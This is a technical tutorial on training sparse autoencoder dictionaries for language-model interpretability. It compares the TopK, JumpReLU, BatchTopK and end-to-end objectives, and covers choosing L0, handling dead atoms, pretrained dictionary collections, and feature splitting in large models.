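TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. The gradient passes unchanged through the k surviving pre-activations and does not reach the rest. The selection itself has no gradient, so it changes only when updates to the weights of the surviving atoms alter the ranking.

This restores the constraint of the L0 problem, but the encoder still doesn't search for the best code, so an amortisation gap remains. In the three-atom example, if the encoder's weights equal the atoms and k is 2, the encoder maps x = d1 + d2 to (0.5, 0.5, 0), although (1, 1, 0) would reconstruct x exactly.

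TopK autoencoders train without a sparsity penalty, so they avoid the shrinkage it causes in the strengths of active atoms. Gao and colleagues checked this by keeping each input's active atoms and solving for the strengths that best reconstructed the input. The strengths rose on average in ReLU autoencoders, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them, but showed no overall rise or fall in TopK autoencoders. The ReLU autoencoders still performed worse than the TopK ones after this correction, which is consistent with the rescaling experiment in the gated paper.

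With 32,768 atoms, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU at the same L0 and about the same error as gated autoencoders. With 131,072 atoms on GPT-2 Small, it harmed the model's predictions less than any of the alternatives. Its advantage over ReLU at an L0 of 128 grew with the size of the dictionary.

TopK uses the same number of atoms on every token, which Gao and colleagues themselves consider probably suboptimal. Using slightly more than k atoms after training lowers the error a little, but using many more raises it well above its level at k. Adding a second loss, computed with 4k atoms and given a weight of one eighth, prevents this rise but slightly reduces accuracy at k. Finding the k largest readings also requires a partial sort, which takes longer than comparing each reading with a threshold.

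### JumpReLU and a price for each atom

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, instead charge a fixed price for each active atom, whatever its strength. A JumpReLU encoder gives every atom its own threshold θ_i:

f_i = z_i if z_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Here z_i is the encoder's reading and ‖f‖₀ is the number of active atoms. For one atom of length 1 with reading a, using the atom at full strength reduces the squared error by a² and adds λ to the penalty, so it lowers the loss when a is greater than √λ. With λ = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.45, and a reading above it keeps its full value.

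The next table compares three objectives on the atoms at 120 degrees, with encoder weights equal to the atoms. The L1 encoder has a bias of −λ/2 = −0.1, and the JumpReLU threshold is 0.45. Each error is the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction.

| Input | L1, λ = 0.2 | TopK, k = 1 | JumpReLU, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | (0.9, 0, 0), error 0.01 | (1, 0, 0), error 0 | (1, 0, 0), error 0 |
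| 0.3·d1 | (0.2, 0, 0), error 0.01 | (0.3, 0, 0), error 0 | (0, 0, 0), error 0.09 |
| d1 + d2 | (0.4, 0.4, 0), error 0.36 | (0.5, 0, 0), error 0.75 | (0.5, 0.5, 0), error 0.25 |

For x = d1, TopK and JumpReLU both give the correct strength of 1, while L1 gives 0.9. On the other inputs, however, JumpReLU drops the weak concept entirely, because including it would reduce the reconstruction error by only 0.09 and add a penalty of 0.2, and TopK must drop one of two equally strong concepts.

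A tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing for a given input, so the slope of the loss with respect to θ_i is zero. But over many inputs, a few readings lie close enough to the threshold to cross it, and the average loss therefore changes smoothly. Its slope is

(G − λ) × p(θ_i)

where p(θ_i) is the density of readings at the threshold, and G is the average increase in squared error from switching off an atom whose reading is exactly there. If G is greater than λ, the atom is worth its price and training lowers the threshold. If G is smaller, training raises it. For an atom on its own, G is θ_i², so the threshold settles at √λ.

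Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues estimate this slope from the readings that fall within a narrow window around the threshold. The autoencoder applies the true jump when it computes the code, but backpropagation substitutes a finite slope inside the window, a method called a straight-through estimator. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few readings fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide. A width of 0.001 worked well across models, with activations scaled to an average squared length of 1.

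The penalty updates only the thresholds. The other weights are trained only on the reconstruction error, so the penalty doesn't shrink the feature activations.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK autoencoders on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 atoms per dictionary and 8 billion training tokens. At equal L0, JumpReLU consistently harmed the model's predictions less than gated autoencoders did, and it matched or slightly beat TopK. Five human raters found the atoms of all three about equally interpretable. The researchers call JumpReLU a mild improvement, which seems fair.

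One drawback is that a few atoms are active on more than 10% of tokens and tend to be harder to interpret. TopK has the same problem, and gated autoencoders have it less. Fewer than 0.06% of the atoms are this active, but they make up a much larger share of the atoms active on an average token. Seventy of them in a dictionary of 131,000 would supply at least seven of that token's active atoms, and the total (L0) was below 100 in these experiments.

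### BatchTopK

BatchTopK keeps TopK's direct control over L0 but lets the number of atoms vary between tokens. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch:

F = BatchTopK(W_e X + b_e)

loss = ‖X − X̂‖²

X holds the n activation vectors of a batch, X̂ their reconstructions, and F their codes. BatchTopK keeps the nk largest readings in the batch, regardless of which vectors they come from. TopK and BatchTopK usually need an extra loss term to prevent dead atoms.

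Suppose a batch contains d1 and d1 + d2, and the budget is three active atoms across the batch. If the encoder weights equal the atoms, the first input has one positive reading, 1, and the second has two, both 0.5. BatchTopK therefore keeps one atom for the first input and two for the second. As in TopK, the gradient flows only through the readings that are kept.

During BatchTopK training, an input's code depends on which other inputs are in its batch. To remove this dependence after training, Bussmann and colleagues record the smallest atom activation kept in each of several batches and use the average as a fixed threshold. The finished encoder is a JumpReLU with the same threshold for every atom. Because BatchTopK keeps the largest atom activations across the whole batch, tokens with unusually long activation vectors can also get more than their share of active atoms.

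Some inputs had a single active atom and others had more than 80. The start-of-text marker, which carries little information, was among the inputs with the fewest.

Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 16, 32 or 64. On both models, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and harmed predictions less. It also beat JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma, it had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every L0, but it harmed predictions less only when L0 was 16. They did not measure interpretability.

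### Training on the model's output

All of these objectives reward an accurate copy of the activation vector, including any parts of it that later layers ignore. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compare the model's predictions instead:

loss = KL(p, p̂) + sparsity penalty

Here p is the model's probability distribution over the next token, p̂ is the distribution when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. A reconstruction error that does not affect the output does not increase this divergence. The gradient passes from the output back through the later layers of the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and then into the decoder and encoder.

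Braun and colleagues report that these dictionaries preserved more of the model's performance with fewer atoms in total and fewer active at once, and were no harder to interpret. This supports the suspicion that ordinary training devotes atoms to structure in the data that the model does not use.

But every training step has to run the later layers forwards and backwards, which can take far more compute than training on stored activations. The KL term also does not require x̂ to resemble x, so a reconstruction could produce the right prediction in a different way from the original activations. And because training has selected the atoms for their effect on the model's output, that effect is no longer an independent check on them.

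### Where the objectives stand in 2026

Later comparisons have confirmed that plain L1 reconstructs activations less accurately than the other objectives, but have not settled how the others rank. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) focuses on BatchTopK and JumpReLU because both are popular and lead on SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark suite.

Their results suggest that reconstruction is a poor way to choose between them. When they trained the newer autoencoders with every atom kept close to its random starting direction, the autoencoders still explained as much variance as a fully trained ReLU autoencoder and only about 6% less than the unrestricted originals. On artificial data with known atoms, plain TopK recovered many more of the atoms than BatchTopK or JumpReLU, although BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK in Bussmann and colleagues'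 comparison.

Papers from 2026 use different training objectives. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU to train a large set of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, citing its slight advantage in earlier work. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses TopK.

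### Setting the target L0

TopK and BatchTopK let one set the L0 directly by choosing k, whereas an L1 penalty requires trying several coefficients to see what L0 each produces. The relationship between the coefficient and the L0 can be erratic. In one series of L1 runs on layer 20 of Gemma-7B, all with the same learning rate, lowering the coefficient from 0.00007 to 0.00005 raised the L0 from 21.3 to 27.8. Lowering it further to 0.00003 reduced the L0 to 25.2, and only 3% of the atoms were still alive.

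JumpReLU normally requires the same kind of trial and error, but Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues also tested a penalty that aims for a particular value:

λ(‖f‖₀ / L0_target − 1)²

He and colleagues trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B towards targets of 80 and 160, with λ = 1. The dictionaries came close to their targets and reconstructed activations about as well as those trained with the ordinary penalty.

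Reconstruction error cannot identify the right target L0, because allowing more active atoms nearly always reduces it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the choice affects more than accuracy, because an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect atoms. A small calculation shows how this can happen.

Suppose two concepts have directions at right angles, and each has a strength of 1 whenever it is present. The first occurs alone in 40% of inputs, the second occurs alone in another 40%, and both occur in the remaining 20%, so the correct average L0 is 1.2. The dictionary has two atoms.

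If only one atom may be active, atoms along the true directions reconstruct single concepts perfectly but miss one concept whenever both occur, which gives an average squared error of 0.20. Tilting each atom about 13 degrees towards the other lowers the error to 0.15, so training tilts the atoms, and each becomes a mixture of the two concepts. The tilted atoms have an inner product of 0.45, although the true directions are orthogonal.

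If two atoms may be active on every input, the true directions reconstruct the inputs without error, but so do two atoms tilted 13 degrees away from each other, so the loss no longer distinguishes between the two pairs. With the tilted pair, an input that contains only the first concept has the code (1.09, 0.26), so the second atom is active even though its concept is absent. BatchTopK can limit the average to 1.2 active atoms per input, which leaves the true directions as the only solution without error.

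If the target is too low, atoms for concepts that often occur together should therefore have unusually large overlaps. If it is too high, some atoms should be active on a large share of inputs, often weakly and for no visible reason. Both signs can have other causes, because some concepts do have similar directions and some are common.

Experiments on language models point the same way:

- **Too low.** Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues replaced trained encoders with a greedy search that could use only 10 atoms. Dictionaries trained at an L0 of about 100 reconstructed activations better under this limit than dictionaries trained at about 10. They caution that many very weak readings may inflate the L0 of ordinary L1 autoencoders.
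- **Too high.** Gao and colleagues looked for single atoms in GPT-2 Small that could detect known properties, such as the sentiment of a text, across 61 tasks. As k rose, detection first improved and then got worse. At k = 512, close to the 768 dimensions of the activation vectors, many atoms were active on a large share of tokens.

Other criteria favour different sparsity levels. Gao and colleagues found that simple token patterns described atoms better when k was small. They also found that a larger k concentrated the effects of removing an atom on fewer output tokens, until the codes became dense. In experiments by He and colleagues, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the explained variance but generally reduced the harm to predictions.

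Published values range from 16 to about 300, and no formula gives the right one for a new layer. The practical approach is to train small dictionaries at several values in that range, then compare the overlap between atoms, the number of atoms active on more than 10% of tokens, and how well each dictionary detects a few labelled concepts.

### Which objective to use

BatchTopK is a sensible default for a new dictionary. It sets the average L0 directly, which makes targets easy to compare, and it lets simple tokens use fewer atoms than complicated ones. TopK is better when every input must have the same number of active atoms. Its recovery of known atoms is also a reason to train at least one TopK dictionary for comparison.

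JumpReLU makes most sense for very large dictionaries, where sorting the readings takes a lot of compute, or when atoms are likely to need different thresholds. The penalty that aims for a target L0 removes its main practical disadvantage, but the width of the window still needs checking. Gated autoencoders produce the same kind of encoder but take more compute to train and reconstruct somewhat less accurately. The main reason to choose one is that fewer of its atoms are active nearly everywhere.

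The L1 penalty, preferably weighted by atom length, is the simplest to implement and is necessary for a fair comparison with the dictionaries from 2023. It makes feature activations too low, so they should be corrected before being used as measurements. End-to-end training is worth the extra compute for finding which directions affect the model's predictions, but it is a poor choice for a faithful account of everything a layer represents.

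## Collecting activations and training the dictionary

Whatever the objective, training a dictionary takes a large supply of activation vectors from the language model.

### Choosing a layer and a site

A dictionary describes the activations at one place in one model, so the first decision is where to record them. The usual sites in a transformer layer are the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the layer has added both.

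Bricken and colleagues recorded the activations of the MLP neurons just after the ReLU. Their MLP layer has 512 neurons but adds to a residual stream with only 128 dimensions, so changes to the activations along at least 384 independent directions have no effect on the layer's output. A dictionary trained on the neurons uses part of its capacity to represent these directions. Recording the MLP layer's output instead, as He and colleagues do for Qwen3, avoids this.

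The choice of layer also matters. Gao and colleagues wanted a late layer that holds many concepts but does not yet specialise in predicting the next token, so they chose layers three quarters of the way through GPT-2 Small and five sixths of the way through GPT-4. In the smallest Qwen3 model that He and colleagues studied, reconstructions of the residual stream harmed predictions little in the first two layers, much more in the next few, and gradually less after that. Reconstructing attention output generally did more harm than reconstructing the other two sites.

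### Sampling and shuffling

Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and kept the activation vectors of 250 tokens from each. They shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors before dividing them into batches of 8,192. Without shuffling, a batch would cover only about 33 passages, and because tokens from one passage share a topic, a language and a format, each training step would fit the dictionary to those few passages.

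A million training steps used just over 8 billion of the vectors, without repeating any. Repeating data or taking too many tokens from each passage produced more dead atoms.

Cunningham and colleagues worked on a much smaller scale, and one training run took less than an hour on a single A40 graphics card. The table compares the two projects.

| | One-layer model (Bricken) | Pythia-70M and 410M (Cunningham) |
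|---|---|---|
| Site | 512 MLP neurons | Mainly the residual stream, 512 or 1,024 numbers wide |
| Text | The Pile | The Pile |
| Activation vectors | About 8 billion, each used once | 5 to 50 million, usually used one to three times |
| Expansion factor | 1 to 256 | 0.5 to 8 |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Separate | Tied, except in some MLP runs |
| Bias subtracted from the input | Yes | No |

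*Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post by a member of the Pythia team, describes the two projects as a form of replication of each other. Both show that the method does not depend on one exact recipe, since Bricken and colleagues used at least 160 times as many vectors as the Pythia team. They chose more data because, in their subjective judgement, it made the atoms sharper and easier to interpret.

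Storing 10 billion vectors of 512 numbers takes about 10 terabytes at two bytes per number, and larger models have wider vectors. Current training code therefore often streams the data, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes. The language model processes text and fills a buffer with activation vectors. The autoencoder trains on random batches from the buffer, which is then refilled with activations from new text.

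Ghosh and colleagues also drop the marker at the start of each text and any vector more than ten times the reference length. Very long vectors can dominate training because, at the same relative error, a vector ten times as long adds a hundred times as much to the squared error. Gao and colleagues deal with this by scaling every vector to length 1, which mainly reduces the weight of the first tokens in each text.

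### Biases and untied weights

Neuron activations after a ReLU are never negative, so their average is above zero. Without a bias, atoms would have to supply this average on every token, which would add to the L1 penalty. To avoid this, the encoder subtracts a shared bias b_d and the decoder adds it back.

Bricken and colleagues introduced the shared bias after autoencoders failed without it on toy problems whose data had an offset. They initialize it to the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. A few extreme vectors shift this point less than they shift the mean.

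They also found that with untied weights, the encoder learns different directions from the atoms. Three of their atoms respond to different kinds of base64, a way of writing data as text. These atoms have similar directions, but their encoder weights point further apart, which makes the three kinds easier to distinguish.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside the team, replicated the work on another one-layer model and reported the results in a comment published with the paper. The median cosine similarity between an atom's direction and its encoder weights was only 0.5. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would have a similarity near zero, so the direction and the encoder weights are clearly related, but tying the weights would force the similarity to 1. Nanda concluded that the weights should stay untied.

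The replication confirmed that many of the atoms were interpretable. It also found that one neuron accounted for most of the direction in only 4% of atoms, while 92% were spread over many neurons.

### Keeping atoms at length 1

The simplest way to keep atoms at length 1 is to rescale them after every training step, but this interferes with Adam, the optimiser that both teams used. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to move all weights by similar amounts, whether their gradients are large or small. Part of an atom's gradient would only change the atom's length. Rescaling cancels that change, but Adam's averages still include that part of the gradient.

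For example, suppose an atom is (0.6, 0.8) and its gradient is (2.92, 4.06). Almost all of the gradient is parallel to the atom, and only the perpendicular part, (−0.08, 0.06), would turn it. Training moves against the gradient, so the atom should turn slightly towards the first axis. Adam's first step instead lowers both numbers by the same amount, say to (0.59, 0.79). Rescaling to unit length gives about (0.598, 0.801), so the atom has turned towards the second axis.

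The solution is to remove the part of the gradient that lies along the atom before passing the rest to Adam. The first step then turns the atom in the right direction, to (0.61, 0.79). Bricken and colleagues report that this correction reduced the loss by a small but real amount. Gao and colleagues also use it, and found that keeping atoms at length 1 slightly improves TopK autoencoders even though no penalty requires it.

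The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, has to fall as the dictionary grows. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the largest rate at which training converged was proportional to one over the square root of the number of atoms, so using four times as many atoms halved that limit. Batch size mattered less, as well-tuned runs with different batch sizes reached about the same final loss. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens to spread the work over many processors.

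### Dead atoms and resampling

Since a ReLU passes no gradient to an inactive atom, an atom that is inactive on all the data stops learning and cannot recover. Bricken and colleagues found that a high learning rate, small batches, repetitive data and long training all increase the number of dead atoms. Their remedy, called resampling, gives dead atoms a new start in six steps:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every atom that has been inactive for the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors.
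2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random activation vectors.
3. Give each vector a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss. A vector with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be chosen.
4. Draw one vector for each dead atom, scale it to length 1, and make it the atom's new direction.
5. Point the atom's encoder weights in the same direction, with a fifth of the average length for live atoms, and set its encoder bias to zero.
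6. Reset Adam's running averages for every weight and bias that changed.

Resampling places new atoms where the dictionary reconstructs worst. Their small encoder weights keep their first activations weak, which limits their effect on the other atoms. Even so, the loss jumps after each round, and resampling too often makes training diverge. All four rounds happen in the first tenth of training, so atoms that die later are not resampled.

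Resampling dead atoms worked better than leaving them alone or giving them new random weights. But Bricken and colleagues caution that they did not rigorously test each of their training techniques separately.

### The auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues give dead atoms a gradient throughout training instead of restarting them at intervals. Let e = x − x̂ be the part of an activation vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Among the atoms that have been inactive for 10 million tokens, they take those with the largest readings, typically 512 of them, and use these to form a reconstruction ê of that error. The training loss becomes

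loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

where α is typically 1/32. The second term, called the auxiliary loss, moves dead atoms towards whatever the live atoms miss. It adds about 10% to the computing cost. On rare occasions in very large runs it produces invalid numbers, and Gao and colleagues then set it to zero.

An earlier version of the idea, "ghost grads", helped a great deal on one-layer models but made little difference in first experiments on larger ones, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A bug that treated every atom as dead at the start of training improved the loss.

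Gao and colleagues combine the auxiliary loss with transposed initialisation, in which each atom's encoder weights start out parallel to its direction, though training can then change them. This probably helps because an atom's first activations then tend to reduce the error. If the encoder weights started out random and unrelated to the atom's direction, the atom would often be active on vectors that point away from that direction, and training would then switch it off.

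Without either measure, up to 90% of the atoms died in a 2-million-atom dictionary for GPT-2 Small. With both, only 7% were dead in a 16-million-atom dictionary for GPT-4, which is still more than a million atoms. The two figures come from different language models, so the difference between them shows only roughly how much the measures helped. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, about 22 million of the 34 million atoms were dead.

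Resampling can still work well. Gao and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 Small for comparison, with four rounds of resampling, and these had about as few dead atoms as the TopK ones. But the auxiliary loss is the better default for TopK and BatchTopK, because it acts gradually and needs no schedule.

### What failure looks like

Counting dead atoms misses those that are almost dead. An atom's density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. Bricken and colleagues plot a histogram of the densities on a logarithmic scale, and in many of their runs it has two peaks. In one example, the peaks are at about one token in 100,000 and about one in 10 million. Almost all the atoms they examined in the higher-density group were interpretable, but almost none of those in the lower-density group were. They call the lower-density group the ultralow density cluster.

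Resampling does not replace these atoms, because an atom active on one token in 10 million would still be active about ten times in 12,500 steps and so would not count as dead. With longer training, more of them become dead. In large dictionaries with a strong L1 penalty, the two groups overlap, but the encoder bias and the inner product between an atom's encoder and decoder weights help to distinguish them.

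In Nanda's replication, more than half of the atoms belonged to this cluster. Their decoder directions differed, but their encoder weights were nearly all the same, and a single input activated 95% of them. The same encoder direction appeared with another random seed, which suggested that it reflected something real in the language model. Nanda could not interpret it, and when he trained an autoencoder that could not use it, a new cluster formed around another direction.

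Anthropic later proposed a less interesting cause. An atom without a useful direction only increases the reconstruction error and sparsity penalty when it is active, so training shrinks its encoder weights on most neurons to nearly zero. A few neurons are weakly active on almost all text. Their input is nearly constant after the encoder subtracts the shared bias, so weights on them can act as an extra negative bias that keeps the atom off. Failing atoms therefore all end up with similar weights. This account is preliminary, but it explains why the direction recurs across seeds and has no clear meaning.

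Gao and colleagues did not see two peaks in their TopK dictionaries. This may be partly because the auxiliary loss acts on any atom that has been inactive for 10 million tokens, which is close to where the left-hand peak would be.

A jump in the loss just after resampling is normal if the loss soon falls again, but a loss that keeps rising means that training is diverging. Gao and colleagues had to cap the size of the gradients at high learning rates to prevent divergence in their GPT-4 runs.

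Cunningham and colleagues had the most trouble with MLP layers, except the early ones. In some dictionaries with twice as many atoms as neurons, fewer than half of the atoms were active enough to interpret, so the usable part was no longer overcomplete. Untying the weights helped but did not solve the problem. Bricken and colleagues obtained overcomplete dictionaries from an MLP layer, but their model had only one layer, and they used resampling and far more data.

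### When to stop and how much data to use

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether training had succeeded but did not find one. They relied instead on the reconstruction error, the number of live atoms, the density histogram and their own reading of individual atoms. Training can sensibly stop once the error and the histogram have both stabilized.

Larger dictionaries need more tokens to converge. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens grew roughly as the number of atoms to the power 0.6 on GPT-2 Small and 0.65 on GPT-4, so doubling the dictionary requires about one and a half times as much data. They lacked the resources to train their 16-million-atom dictionary to convergence, even though they trained it on 40 billion tokens.

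The amount of data worth using for smaller dictionaries depends on their purpose. Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 atoms on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and compared them with dictionaries trained on 500 million. They used three language models and four kinds of autoencoder. With 25 or 50 million vectors, the reconstructions preserved the models' predictions almost as well as with 500 million, and with 5 million they did only modestly worse. Most other benchmark scores did not rise steadily with more data.

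The atoms took much longer to settle. Ghosh and colleagues paired each atom with one from the 500-million-vector dictionary. They counted a match only if the encoder weights and the decoder directions both gave the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Gemma-2-2B dictionary | 5 million vectors | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |

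Rare atoms probably explain much of this difference between reconstruction and matching. An atom active on one token in 100,000 has about 50 examples in 5 million vectors and 5,000 in 500 million, but contributes very little to the average error in either case.

Dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starts also disagree, so the unmatched atoms are not necessarily wrong. The study doesn't show whether billions of vectors are worth using, because its largest dataset is about a sixteenth the size of Bricken and colleagues'. Fifty million vectors are often enough to compare objectives or hyperparameters, but anyone who plans to study individual atoms should use at least several hundred million.

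Random sampling is a safer way to choose the vectors than farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the vector furthest from those already selected. Ghosh and colleagues found that farthest-point sampling gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but generally worse reconstruction. At the smallest budget, the selected vectors were 29% longer than average, so the dictionary learned from an unrepresentative sample.

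### Downloading a dictionary instead

Many users do not need to train their own dictionary. The table lists four large collections of trained dictionaries, with the sizes that He and colleagues give.

| Collection | Language models | Sites | Atoms per dictionary | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,000 to 256,000 | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,000 to 256,000 | JumpReLU |
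| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 32,000 or 128,000 | TopK |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | 32,000 to 80,000 | TopK |

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) has the widest coverage, with dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one activation vector. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, each dictionary for a base model has a version fine-tuned for the corresponding chat model. The team also writes there that it has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

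This difference between base and chat models matters when choosing a collection of trained dictionaries. Qwen-Scope covers the base versions of Qwen3, so He and colleagues trained their own dictionaries for the chat versions and promised to release them.

Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page includes a few lines of code for loading a dictionary with SAELens, a Python library. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing atoms, hosts a demonstration, and Google DeepMind provides a tutorial notebook on training a JumpReLU autoencoder.

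### What training costs

Training a whole collection of dictionaries takes a lot of computing power. Shi and colleagues report that the first Gemma Scope, with more than 400 dictionaries, took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. That averages about one two-thousandth of GPT-3's training computation per dictionary. In another study, He and colleagues used 14 graphics cards and between 5 and 9 billion tokens for each of their three language models.

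A small research group can train a single dictionary. Shi and colleagues list two recent studies of Gemma-2-2B that used 500 million training tokens. They also cite dictionaries for small chess and Othello models, each trained on 300 million tokens in less than 24 hours on one A100 card.

A dictionary of 65,536 atoms for Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, needs about 5 gigabytes of memory for the weights, their gradients and Adam's running averages. By a rough count, training it takes about as much computation per token as running the language model up to the middle layer, and training a dictionary of 16,384 atoms takes about a quarter as much. Several small dictionaries can be trained on the same stream of activation vectors, so training a few sizes or random seeds together takes much less computation than training each separately.

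## Choosing the number of atoms

A larger dictionary takes more computation and data to train. It also has atoms for rarer and more specific things, sometimes at the expense of general ones. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on the activations of the same 512 neurons, so readers can compare how dictionaries of different sizes represent the same subject.

### How atoms split

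In the dictionary with 512 atoms, one atom is active on all base64 text. With 4,096 atoms, three atoms divide this text between them, and with 16,384, many more do. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Two of the three atoms are easy to describe. One responds mainly to letters in base64 text and the other mainly to digits. They predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit atom gives much less weight to further digits. This is because the tokenizer usually groups neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is usually not followed by another digit.

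The third atom had no obvious rule, but it responded especially strongly to the token ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces. This was the clue that the atom responds to base64 text that encodes readable characters. All of its strongest examples contained such text, and none of the other two atoms' strongest examples did. The researchers had not expected a one-layer model to make this distinction.

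Splitting also explains why several atoms in small dictionaries are active on every occurrence of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. The model could predict what follows that token without using its MLP layer, so an MLP direction for it seems pointless. But the small dictionary's "P" atom merges many atoms that larger dictionaries separate, each active in a different context and with different effects on the prediction.

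The pattern is not a simple tree, because atoms at one size can merge as well as split at the next.

### A hundred atoms for "the"

In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred atoms respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. Bricken and colleagues had not expected these token-in-context atoms. A dictionary could use fewer atoms by having one for "the" and one for physics, both active on "the" in a physics text. For 100 words in 100 contexts, that would take 200 atoms, compared with 10,000 if each pair had its own.

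One explanation is that the sparsity penalty favours overly specific atoms. Suppose the directions for "the" and for physics are orthogonal, and each is present with strength 1. Two separate atoms would have a total strength of 2. A single atom pointing midway between them reproduces the same vector with strength 1.41, which reduces the L1 penalty by 29% and halves the number of active atoms. Training could therefore produce atoms for pairs that the model does not treat as units, and a better objective might recover the separate parts.

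The other explanation is that the model really represents the pairs. If it represented "the" and physics separately, one would favour words that follow "the", the other would favour physics words, and their effects on the next token would add up. A separate direction for the pair allows sharper predictions. Bricken and colleagues think this explanation is at least partly true.

More specific atoms also have more specific effects. An atom for "the" in mathematical prose makes "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely to come next, while one for "the" in machine learning does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". This is only weak evidence that the model represents each combination as a single feature. An atom midway between the directions for "the" and machine learning would also make machine learning nouns more likely, even if the model represented the two separately.

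Later work gives the first explanation more support. Training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary can break some atoms into smaller parts. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites an example from earlier research in which an atom for Einstein splits into parts for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". This shows that atoms need not be the smallest meaningful units, though the model may still use the combination as a unit. Each explanation could be right for different atoms.

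### Scaling to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In 2024, two teams showed that sparse autoencoders could also be trained on large production models.

| Language model | Atoms | Dead | Live atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | About 15 million |

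Counting dead atoms can exaggerate the difference in size between dictionaries. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has eight times as many atoms as the middle one, but only about 4.3 times as many live atoms.

Both teams used smaller runs to fit scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how the loss changes with size and computation. The computation needed to train a dictionary is roughly proportional to the number of atoms times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues found that the lowest achievable loss fell approximately as a power of the computation. As computation increased, the optimal numbers of atoms and training steps both grew, with the number of atoms growing somewhat faster.

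Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for TopK dictionaries on GPT-4 that had trained to convergence:

E = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Here n is the number of atoms, k is the number active on each token, and E is the share of the variance that the reconstruction misses. With k = 32, this becomes approximately

E = 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

The formula predicts an error of 42% with 131,072 atoms, 36% with a million and 30% with 16 million. Each doubling of n, the number of atoms, removes about 11% of the error that depends on n, but no number of atoms brings the total error below 20%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remaining error may include unstructured noise or structure of another kind. They also found that larger language models need more atoms to reach the same error at the same k.

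A modest reconstruction error can make a model's predictions much worse. When reconstructions from the 16-million-atom dictionary replaced GPT-4's activations, GPT-4's prediction loss rose to the level expected of a model trained with 10% as much computation.

### Which concepts a dictionary covers

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet show both splitting and new concepts. One San Francisco atom in the smallest dictionary becomes two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also have atoms for earthquakes, while the same part of the smallest dictionary has none.

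Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found atoms for only about 60% of them. To check whether a concept had an atom, they gave the model a prompt that named the concept and took the five atoms that were most active on the last token. A language model then described each atom, and a person judged whether the description specifically identified the concept.

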